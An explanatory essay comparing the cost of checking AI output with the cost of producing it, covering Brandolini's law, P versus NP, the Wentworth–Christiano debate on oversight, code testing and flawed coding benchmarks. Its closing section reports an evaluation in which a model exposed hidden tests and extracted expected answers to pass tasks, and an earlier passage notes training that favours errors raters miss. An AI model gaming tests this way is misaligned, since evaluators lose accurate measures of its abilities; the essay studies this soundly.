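# The cost of checking AI output compared with the cost of producing it

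## What it means to check a claim, and what it costs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn a written request into an essay, a computer program, a proof or a piece of advice, usually within seconds or minutes. The result may be wrong, so whoever asked for it has to check it before relying on it. Checking a claim means finding out whether it is true from evidence other than how confident it sounds. The work this takes varies a great deal. A phone call can settle what time a shop closes, but a reader checking a prediction that a pension fund will do well over the next thirty years can only study the fund's past performance and wait to see whether the prediction was right.

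Generation cost is the time, money and skill it takes to produce a claim or a piece of work, and verification cost is what it takes to find out whether that claim or work is right. The cost ratio is verification cost divided by generation cost, so a ratio below one means that checking costs less than producing. Both costs have to be in the same unit, which in practice means putting a price on skill, since an hour of a specialist's time costs more than an hour of a non-specialist's.

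The ratio of checking cost to production cost can rise without checking getting any harder. Suppose an analyst needs twenty hours to write a market report and a colleague needs five hours to check it, so the cost ratio is 0.25. If a model writes the same report in three minutes, the colleague still needs five hours, and the ratio is 100. A checked report now takes about five hours of work instead of twenty-five, but a colleague with a forty-hour week can check only eight reports a week, however many the model writes. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of discovery by AI, shows more generally that when verification costs much more than generation, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much the verifiers can check.

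### Cheap, equal and expensive checks

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), gives examples of tasks that take less time, about the same time, or more time to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates. Checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once, and the checker doesn't need to know how the solver got there. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, because the checker has to add them again. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, since following somebody else's code can take as long as writing one's own. His example of a claim that takes much longer to check than to state is a novel diet of only bison and broccoli, which can be proposed in a line but would take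 years to test for benefits to the general population.

An unreliable producer does little harm when its answers are easy to check. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John D. Cook calls generative AI notoriously unreliable, but says this is acceptable if verifying a solution is far easier than generating it. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, G the cost of generating one answer and V the cost of checking it, and suppose that the check never errs. Someone who keeps asking until an answer passes needs 1/p attempts on average, so a right answer costs an average of (G + V)/p. If one sudoku answer in ten is right and each check takes a minute, the checking takes about ten minutes. If one diet in ten works and each trial takes five years, the trials take about fifty years when run one after another.

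The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on, since a person can judge each of them in seconds. They do not test this reading of the market, but it fits the algebra and what Wei calls "verifier's law", the prediction that AI will come to solve whatever is solvable and easy to verify.

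People noticed well before language models that some claims take much more effort to check than to make. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini formulated what is now called Brandolini's law, which holds that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched a television debate between Silvio Berlusconi, the former prime minister, and the journalist Marco Travaglio.

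The factor of ten is a figure of speech, and the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *bullshit asymmetry principle*, asked when the law is true. One reason he gives for the law is that suggesting something might be so is much easier than showing conclusively that it is not. For example, a single anomalous experiment on cold fusion drew wide attention, and working out what had gone wrong took a lot of effort. A reader who signs as Kaiser replied that the law is false, because mathematicians quickly dismiss obviously wrong proofs, and because Brian Wansink, a researcher on eating habits, spent far longer building up his discredited findings than his critics spent exposing them. Gelman granted the point about Wansink. Another reader did not, because Wansink's conclusions had by then become common beliefs about food, which someone still had to correct.

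Much of that quarrel is about what to count. Spotting the error in Wansink's papers was fairly cheap, and persuading the public was not. Verification cost covers only the finding out. With that settled, Kaiser's examples and Brandolini's can both stand, because the cost ratio is a property of the particular claim and no single number fits them all. (For AI-written false articles somebody has priced both sides, in *VEX-Bench* (2026), and for the cheapest models the ratio is far above ten.)

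### What goes into a check

In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, the computer scientist Jiaqi Ma (2026) lists the tasks involved in checking a scientific paper. A checker has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including unstated ones), see whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. Ma analyzes what reviewers do but doesn't estimate how long each task takes. The list also applies well to ordinary claims.

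Checking a claim starts with working out what it means. A model might write, in a briefing for a company's directors, that a four-day week raises productivity. Productivity could mean output per hour or output per week, and when hours fall the two can move in opposite directions. "Raises" could refer to every firm, most firms or a handful that tried it. Ma attributes the difficulty to prose. An author who has thought a matter through has something like a map of claims, evidence and dependencies. Writing turns the map into a reading order, and the checker has to reconstruct the map from the text. Ma also notes that an author can now skip the map and have an AI system produce the prose. The checker may then be trying to reconstruct an argument that nobody made.

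Next, the directors need the studies behind the sentence, which may be in an appendix, behind a paywall or in a firm's private files. The model may also have made them up.

Studies are of little use to a reader who lacks the skill to judge them. For example, firms that volunteer for a trial of the four-day week may be the ones that expected it to go well, and a reader with no training in statistics may never think of that. Ma finds that most of the effort of checking papers goes into this kind of judgment. A reviewer can often form a first opinion on whether a paper is new or important from the abstract and a knowledge of the field, but checking its claims means following long chains of reasoning through the evidence and methods. Catalini and colleagues expect this skill to become scarcer, because people acquire it by doing the routine junior work that AI is taking over. Their forecast comes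 from an economic model, but the mechanism is plausible.

Some claims can't be checked without waiting. The directors mostly want to know whether a four-day week would raise productivity at their own company, and they can't learn that by reading. They would have to try it for, say, a year and compare the results. Ma's list leaves out this kind of waiting because it concerns finished papers. Catalini and colleagues include it in their model, where human time and the delay before feedback arrives both limit how far the cost of verification can fall. More reviewers or faster computers can shorten the reading, but they do little to shorten a year-long trial. The bison diet is slow to check for the same reason.

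Finally, Ma points out that an author structures an argument once, but each person who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If twenty directors each spend three hours checking the sentence about the four-day week, the company spends sixty hours on one fact. The directors can avoid repeating the work if nineteen of them trust the twentieth's check.

This list shows why a solved sudoku is so easy to check. The claim is explicit, the grid is the evidence, a child has the skill, and nobody has to wait. Each reader still has to repeat the check, but it takes only a minute.

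Checking whether a claim is true and checking whether the evidence supports it are separate tasks, and one can take much more work than the other. In the discussion under his post, Gelman mentions the claim that beautiful parents are more likely than others to have daughters. Proving it false would be hard, perhaps impossible, but showing that the evidence for it is extremely weak is not so hard. The easier check shows only that there is no good reason to believe the claim. That is often enough to act on, but it would be a mistake to report it as a refutation.

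### When the check is wrong

A check can accept a wrong claim or reject a right one. The miss rate is the share of wrong claims that it accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of right claims that it rejects. The term "false positive" can refer to either error. In *NOVA*, the "false-positive rate" is the share of invalid items that the verifier accepts, which is the miss rate. In medicine, a false positive is a test that reports a disease the patient does not have, which is a false alarm.

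Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and a quick check misses 60% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Check passes | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right claims | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| All claims | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Before the check, one claim in ten was wrong. Among the 915 claims that passed, about one in fifteen was wrong. More than half of the 85 claims the check rejected were right.

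Suppose the quick check takes a minute per claim and a careful check, which never errs, takes an hour. Checking all 1,000 claims carefully takes 1,000 hours. Running the quick check first takes about 17 hours and leaves a reader who wants to know which claims are right with 915 to check carefully, for a total of about 932 hours. That saves 7% of the time but loses 45 right claims. Carefully rechecking the rejected claims to recover them brings the total to 1,017 hours, which is more than checking everything carefully from the start. If the same quick check missed only 2% of wrong claims, it would leave two wrong claims among 857, and for many purposes the reader could stop there.

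How much work a check takes means little unless we also know how often it misses errors. Someone who re-adds only the last nine of the 900 columns in Wei's addition sum does a hundredth of the work. But if the answer has a single wrong digit, equally likely to be anywhere, they will miss it 99 times in 100. Finding out whether the whole sum is right still takes as much work as before.

Automated checkers could reduce the human work of checking, but Ma reports that they do poorly at finding significant errors in scientific manuscripts. On recent benchmarks, their recall (the share of errors they catch) falls far below what filtering would need. At least one of the benchmarks Ma relies on, which tests whether social science results can be reproduced, dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share blind spots with the AI that produced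 the work, a problem that better scores would not necessarily remove. Two AI checkers may also share blind spots with each other. If each misses 60% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss 36%. If they miss the same errors, they still miss 60%, and the second check adds confidence without catching anything more.

### Why the look of a text no longer helps

Readers used to avoid much of this checking by judging how well a report was written. A careful, fluent, well-organised report had probably taken a lot of time, and people who put in that time had usually done the rest of the work too. Ma describes the effort once needed to produce a scientific paper as a rough filter. Writing a plausible paper took expertise, data and revision, so plausibility was some evidence of reliability. A language model can make sound and empty arguments equally polished at almost no cost.

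Better models help by making errors rarer, but the errors that remain look exactly like the correct passages around them. A reader therefore has to check ten claims on average to find one error when a tenth of the claims are wrong, and a hundred when a hundredth are. Ma argues that the quality of the best models doesn't matter here, because anyone who profits from plausible text can still use worse ones.

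The clearest evidence that polish once carried information and then stopped doing so comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with short written proposals. They measured how closely each proposal was tailored to the job and used click data to see how long the worker had spent on it. Before language models spread, tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids that ran from $30 to $250. After language models spread, that advantage fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored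 ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without the signal. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The changes observed in the actual market were smaller. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, followed the same site after it introduced the AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by about 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which letters those were. They found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion over the months they covered, but they treat this result as preliminary.

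*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and used a statistical detector to estimate which abstracts had involved a language model. More complex writing went with a higher chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of model use, but with a lower chance among papers that had them. The same reversal appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The detector is imperfect, publication is only a stand-in for quality, and the researchers do not claim to show cause. Scientists who rely on a model for their prose may differ from those who don't in ways the data cannot capture. The data end in June 2024, before much stronger models arrived. Even so, these figures suggest that a reader who took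 complex prose as a good sign in a model-assisted paper would have done worse than one who ignored it.

In both settings people look for another shortcut once the old one fails. The employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which summarise their past jobs on the site; the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Kusumegi and colleagues expect journal editors to fall back on authors' names and institutions. Looking up a reputation takes much less effort than checking the work, and a reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, but relying on it puts good newcomers at a disadvantage.

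## How to tell in advance whether a claim will be cheap to check

Much of the optimism about handing work to AI systems rests on the belief that checking an answer takes less effort than producing it. Everyday experience supports this up to a point, since most people can tell that a soup is too salty even if they can't cook. Another source of support is the P versus NP problem in computer science, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

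### Solutions that come with a certificate

A certificate is extra material that a producer sends with a claim so that someone else can confirm it quickly. For example, "89 and 97" is a certificate for the claim that 8,633 is not prime, meaning that it is the product of two smaller numbers. Checking the certificate takes one multiplication. Without it, someone who tried dividing 8,633 by each prime in turn would succeed on the 24th attempt, with 89. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the same example with two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them from the product alone is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difference.

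Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this sudoku have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, is in NP because a filled-in grid is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker who can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Nobody has proved this, or that factoring is one of the slow problems.

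Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short certificates only when the answer is yes. A filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows of a short certificate that would work for every large sudoku that has no solution. The checker may have to rule out every way of filling in the grid.

### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people draw far too much from the conjecture that P ≠ NP. NP consists, by definition, of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that checking a solution is easier than finding one among problems that are easy to check. He calls this "rather a less impressive claim". Even this claim is too broad, because P ≠ NP means that the gap exists for some problems in NP, not for all of them. Addition, for example,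 is in NP, but checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as working it out.

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. *Halting Problem*, a University of Washington lecture slide, outlines the reason. If a tester could read any program and its input and always report correctly whether the program halts, someone could use it to write a second program. This second program would read a program's text, use the tester to determine whether that program halts when run on its own text, and then run forever if the tester reports yes or stop if it reports no. If the second program were run on its own text, it would do the opposite of whatever the tester reported, so no such tester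 can exist.

The newsletter Computer Things describes a more general result, Rice's theorem. No method can answer a question about how a program behaves when it runs for all possible programs, unless the answer is the same for all of them. That rules out a perfect bug finder. Methods that work on a limited kind of program are still possible, but they take much more time and effort than doing the same job with a universal halting tester would.

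Several commenters thought Wentworth's halting example proves less than it seems to. Anyone who receives the "hello" program can see that it halts, because nothing in it repeats. The programs that are impossible to check are other ones, which the producer had no need to write. One commenter pointed out that "generating" means something different in this example than it does for sudoku. A sudoku solver and checker are given the same puzzle, whereas in the halting example the producer chooses the program and the checker must handle any program it receives.

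Another commenter gave a clearer example. A semiprime is a number with exactly two prime factors, such as 8,633. Anyone can make a huge one by multiplying two large primes, but recognising one from the product alone would take factoring, which is infeasible at that size. If the producer sends the two primes along with the number, checking it is trivial. A third commenter concluded that a checker should ask for a proof that the program halts, and send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. A chatbot's claim about the productivity of a four-day week usually comes without the information that would make it easy to check.

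### Sending doubtful work back

Paul Christiano, who has researched how people can supervise AI systems, replied that the belief comes from experience, not really from P and NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them more easily than they can write it. He answered the halting example with an analogy to a pile of sand. Someone asked for a pile more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, measuring it takes precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the recipient can ask for a taller one.

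Sending back all doubtful work means rejecting many answers that were right, so more answers have to be produced. The average cost still follows the formula for repeated attempts, (G + V)/p, but V is now the cost of a quick look, and p is replaced by q, the smaller share of answers that are both right and plainly right. Suppose that half of a model's programs work but only one in ten is simple enough to confirm in two minutes. The checker spends about twenty minutes on average to find an acceptable one, and producing the rejected programs adds almost nothing. The method fails when q is zero. For example, no new diet is plainly good for people's health on the day someone proposes it, so asking for another doesn't help.

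Wentworth thought the halting example showed how hard it is to check every possible input, rather than how hard borderline cases are. He argued that such checking is especially hard when an adversary is looking for inputs that will fool both the checker and the checker's tools. He also thought Christiano's everyday cases were a biased sample, because people outsource work that is easy to check. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything. He wrote that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence.

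Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The arithmetic supports his second point when the harms are small and repeated. An employer with a one-in-three chance of catching each of a contractor's false invoices, independently of the others, has less than a 2% chance of missing ten in a row. But later chances to catch fraud don't help if the first miss is a disaster.

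They also disagreed about security holes in software. Both accepted that these are hard to find, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. Christiano argued that a flaw is still quite easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and he asked for a counterexample. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something harmful, and found that a layperson could recognise the tricks quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples even if they were common, and he cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence that people can't always follow a correct objection. That evidence is weak because, as another commenter noted, juries can also go wrong by misunderstanding or ignoring the legal criteria. Christiano's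 evidence is limited to a handful of contest entries. He also suggested looking for problems that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice, but neither of them reported a systematic search.

Another reader raised a difficulty that the exchange left unresolved. If an AI system keeps pointing out problems and someone keeps fixing them, the user still has no reason to believe that none remain.

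### Easier than producing, but still not easy

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to a single belief. He took Christiano to think that checking solutions is generally easy, and he disagreed, using things in his own house as evidence. He expected that if he picked an object at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so the makers have little reason to fix them. In the comments, he gave the example of a sore neck caused by a badly placed screen. People tilt their heads without noticing, the pain comes hours later, and it takes some investigation to connect the two.

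Christiano did not take part in that discussion, but a commenter who spoke for both of them replied that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. They believed that checking is *easier than producing*, not that it is *easy*. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter to this argument only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Others added that they could tell whether a bottle was watertight or a pepper grinder worked without knowing how to make either. One wrote that Christiano considers it hard to judge whether a job applicant is any good, which hardly fits the view Wentworth attributed to him.

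One claim is about a ratio and the other is about an amount. A paper might take its authors a thousand hours to produce and a careful referee fifty hours to check. The ratio of checking time to production time is then 0.05, but fifty hours is still more than most readers will spend. The ratio also depends on whose production time is counted. For the market report, it was 0.25 against the analyst's time and 100 against the model's. A firm deciding whether to use the model at all should look at the comparison with the analyst, which is the one Christiano's side has in mind. When it decides how many reports to order, it should look at the comparison with the model, because the model will produce reports faster than people can check them.

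Wentworth answered that the properties people can easily check seldom include all the ones they care about. A buyer can see that a chair has a back and no sharp edges, and can easily get somebody else to make such a chair, but can't easily tell whether it will hurt after a year at a desk. If even one essential property is hard to check, being able to check the others doesn't make it safe to delegate the job.

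This seems right, but the household goods are weaker evidence than they look. Wentworth was predicting what thorough research would find, and he agreed that testing the prediction would take a great deal of effort. One commenter had the opposite experience. When he learned more about popular products, he mostly discovered clever features he hadn't known about.

### Errors that somebody points out

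In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike also argued that finding and confirming are separate jobs. People will have trouble finding subtle bugs in a large program written by a language model, but if a second model identifies a faulty line and an input that makes it fail, a person can run that input to check. Leike called the principle "evaluation is easier than generation". He gave the examples of sport, where spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play, and smartphones, which are easier to choose than to build. He acknowledged exceptions, such as handwritten signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. An audience member pointed out that the reverse is true of digital signatures, which are very hard to forge without the secret key but which anyone can verify.

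In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize the belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone supplies. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers both tasks, so checking a supplied statement is easier but not always possible.

Leike hoped to extend the principle in steps. At level one are tasks that people can judge reliably on their own. At level two are tasks that they can judge with the help of an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. At level three they need a level-two assistant, whose own work they can judge only with the level-one assistant's help, and so on. In an experiment that he described, people who saw critiques written by a model found more flaws in summaries than people who worked alone, including flaws that the researchers had planted, although he called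 the effect fairly subtle. (Having two AI systems argue against each other is a related idea, which a later section on cheaper checks describes.)

Leike acknowledged that an assistant may miss bugs, and that people can confirm only the bugs it reports. Demonstrating a bug may take a complicated test, which itself needs checking. He also didn't know how to tell which level a task belongs to, and so when to trust the assistant. He expected the principle to hold for academic research, but flaws in a summary are far easier to confirm than most flaws in a scientific argument, because the summary comes with its source text.

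### Four questions to ask of a claim

A claim is usually easier to check if there is a written specification, a precise statement of what the output is supposed to do or show. Grinnell College's *Program Verification* (2007), a course page, divides a program's specification into conditions that must hold before the program runs and conditions that must hold afterwards. A program that sorts names should start with a list of names and end with the same names in alphabetical order. If the specification leaves out "the same names", a program that always returns an empty list will satisfy it. Wentworth has no specification for the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. More computing power wouldn't help him find it, because he can't say what the computer should compute. Chess has written rules, so a spectator can see who won without understanding the winner's strategy.

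Writing a formal specification of what a program should do also takes work, and Wentworth argued in 2024 that it takes at least as much as writing the program. Better tools may already be changing this. Willison (2025) reports computer scientist Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets its specification) into ordinary use, because language models make the difficult tools easier to work with. Somebody still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they wanted.

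A claim is usually easier to check when one example can settle it than when it covers every case. A single input can show that a program has a bug, but no single input can show that it has none. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Finding one false statement is enough to show that the essay contains a mistake. One reader of Wentworth's 2022 post gave the example of a plan that is supposed to contain no secret message, where it isn't easy to be sure even with the whole plan in hand. A proof can make a claim about every case easy to check. For example, the sum of any two even numbers is even because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and that one line covers infinitely many cases. A single case can neither confirm nor refute a claim about averages, such as the claim that a drug helps most people.

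One way to predict how hard a claim will be to check is to ask whether the evidence exists now or will exist only after some outcome. One engineer who commented on Wentworth's 2024 post listed ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, including hydrogenated vegetable oil and supersonic passenger aircraft. Sometimes even the outcome doesn't settle the question. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers who each make one part of a product that fails if any part is wrong. If the product fails at launch, the worker who made one small connector still doesn't know whether that part was good. For claims about the past, there is no outcome left to wait for, and the evidence may have been lost.

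A partial check is less reliable when the producer could profit from passing a faulty item. Honest mistakes can fall anywhere, so checking a random part of the work will catch some of them. A dishonest producer who knows which part the checker looks at will put the fault somewhere else. Re-adding only the last nine columns of the 900-digit sum has a small chance of catching an honest slip, but no chance of catching an error planted by someone who knows which columns will be checked. The same problem can arise with an AI system that has no motive to deceive, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and this training can favour errors that raters overlook over errors they spot.

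One way to make checking easier is to restrict what the producer may submit. Many websites don't let visitors post HTML, the language of web pages, because harmful code is easy to hide in it. They accept markdown instead, a simple notation for headings, bold type and similar formatting, and so avoid most of the work of checking for harmful code.

The table applies the questions to one claim from each of six fields. The answers are judgments about typical cases.

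| Claim | Written specification? | One example or all cases? | Evidence now or later? | Profit from a faulty item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: this program puts any list of names in alphabetical order | Yes, in a sentence or two | All lists, though one bad result refutes it | Now, by running the program or proving it correct | Little, unless a seller gets paid on delivery |
| Proof: this argument shows that there are infinitely many primes | Yes, the statement and the rules of logic | Infinitely many numbers, but a finite list of steps | Now, on the page | Some credit, until a reader finds the gap |
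| Citation: this paper reports a 12% fall in accidents | Yes, the paper exists and gives that figure | One lookup | Now, if the reader can get the paper | Some, for a writer who needs support |
| Medicine: this drug prevents strokes in people over 60 | Only after someone fixes the dose, the comparison and the period | Neither; it takes many patients | Later, after a trial | Yes, the maker sells more |
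| History: high taxes brought down the Western Roman Empire | No, historians have no agreed test for "brought down" | Neither; it takes many sources, read together | Only what has survived | Sometimes, for a political cause |
| Strategy: entering the Indian market will double our profits in five years | Partly; "double" is exact, but the cause is not | One outcome, which other causes also affect | Later, in five years | Yes, an adviser collects the fee first |

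A missing specification is the biggest obstacle to checking a claim, because without one the checker can't say what would count as evidence. When the checker has both a specification and the evidence, even a claim about infinitely many cases can be easy to check, as with a proof. An incentive to cheat matters most when the checker looks at only part of the work, and much less when someone follows every step of a proof.

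These answers depend on the particular claim, not its field. The historical claim "The letter in the archive carries the date 3 May 1847" takes one lookup to check, while a team of specialists may be unable to verify a claim about code such as "this program will never leak a customer's data." A single piece of advice usually mixes claims that are easy to check with claims that are hard to check. An adviser who recommends entering the Indian market may also state how fast that market grew last year, which a reader can look up in minutes. A wrong figure gives the reader a reason to doubt the adviser, but a correct one does little to show that profits will double.

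## Checking code by running it

Code is one of the easiest kinds of AI output to check, because a computer can run it and show what it does. Programmers mainly check whether a program runs, whether it passes a set of tests, whether another programmer accepts it, and whether it keeps working once people depend on it. Each check tends to take longer than the one before, so it makes sense to do them in that order and skip the slower ones if the program fails a faster one.

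### Does it run?

Starting a program takes seconds and little skill. It exposes misspelled commands, missing pieces and crashes. A program that won't start is usually faulty, though sometimes the problem is how the computer is set up.

This check misses every program that runs but gives a wrong answer. Computers store each letter as a number, and in the usual numbering all the capital letters come before all the small ones. If the program from the last section that alphabetizes names sorts by these numbers, it puts "de Souza" after "Zhang", yet it runs on every list without an error message.

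### Does it pass the tests?

A test suite is a set of inputs with expected results. One test for the name sorter might supply "Chen, Ahmed, Baker" and expect "Ahmed, Baker, Chen" back. Once somebody has written the tests, a computer can run hundreds of them in seconds and repeat them after every change, so they are good at catching changes that break working code. Most of the effort goes into writing them, because the writer has to know the right answers and think of the cases that might go wrong. The faulty sorter passes the test above and would pass a hundred similar ones, so the fault goes unnoticed until somebody tests a name like "de Souza".

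A programmer can also have the computer generate random inputs. Nobody has worked out the expected results for these, so the programmer needs another way to judge the output. For the sorter, a few lines of code can check each output against the specification from the last section, which requires the same names in alphabetical order. But if that code compares letters by the same numbers as the sorter, it will accept the wrong order.

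Suppose a program fails on one input in 10,000. The chance that 1,000 independent random tests all miss the bug is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. After 10,000 tests the chance is still 37%, and getting it down to 5% takes about 30,000 tests, which a computer running 1,000 tests a second finishes in half a minute. If testing misses the bug and people then use the program a million times a day, the program will fail about 100 times a day.

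By the same arithmetic, if 1,000 random tests all pass, a reader can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in 1,000, and less confident of any lower failure rate. This holds only if the random inputs resemble the ones people will type. For example, if the computer capitalises every name it makes up, no number of tests will find the fault with "de Souza".

### Security and maintainability

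A program is secure only if no input makes it do harm. Suppose somebody has hidden a back door in a login page, and it lets in anyone who types a particular string of eight lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a thousand random tests would have roughly a one in 209 million chance of hitting the right one, while the person who planted it needs one attempt. Tests written by hand don't help much either, because they check that the program does what it should, and the back door is something extra.

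Figures on how often AI-written code contains security flaws come mostly from firms that sell security products. The blogger Philipp Dubach reports that one of them, Veracode, tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found that 45% of the code introduced a flaw from a standard list of serious web vulnerabilities. This figure is second-hand and comes from an interested party, so it supports little more than the view that such flaws are common. The next section discusses mathematical proof, which can cover every input at once.

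Maintainability is the ease with which people can change a program later. For example, an online shop's code might have the sales tax rate typed into eleven separate places and still pass every test. When the rate rises, somebody updates only ten of them, and the shop starts undercharging some customers. A test written with the original code could have caught this only if its writer had thought of changing the rate, because the error comes from a later edit.

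Studies disagree about how AI affects code maintainability. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking AI coding tools to lasting increases in complexity. It also cites a controlled experiment in which developers who later extended code written with AI help had no more trouble than those who extended other code.

### When the tests are wrong

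AI companies use test suites to compare models, so errors in the tests can distort estimates of what the models can do. The best-known suite is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, which OpenAI published in August 2024. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write the fix, or patch. The model never sees the tests, which come from the human programmer's fix, and its patch succeeds only if it passes all of them.

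OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems, which the company chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems.

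In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for a tool that draws diagrams of code required a new function called `get_annotation`. The description did not give that name, so a patch that solved the problem under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests required work beyond what the description covered. In one case, a programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function together, and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

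These are false alarms, since the tests rejected patches that did what the description asked. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the 362 problems that o3 solved more reliably. OpenAI had chosen the 500 problems from a pool of 1,699 after three experts reviewed each one, about 5,100 reviews in all, to remove flaws like these.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. For certain problems, every leading model it examined could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. Passing such a test is weak evidence that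 the model could fix a fault it had never read about.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but it withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment. Five engineers also reviewed each one separately. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

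Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete patch could pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure of 4.1%. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If a model passes 80% of the tasks and 30% of them are broken, then at least 10% of the tasks are both broken and passed. The model may have passed these by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement, or because the tests accepted incomplete work.

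### Passing without doing the work

A model can also pass a test by exploiting the test itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that measures what AI systems can do, found this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. On one task, the model's trial submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software.

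METR reports its results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
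| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

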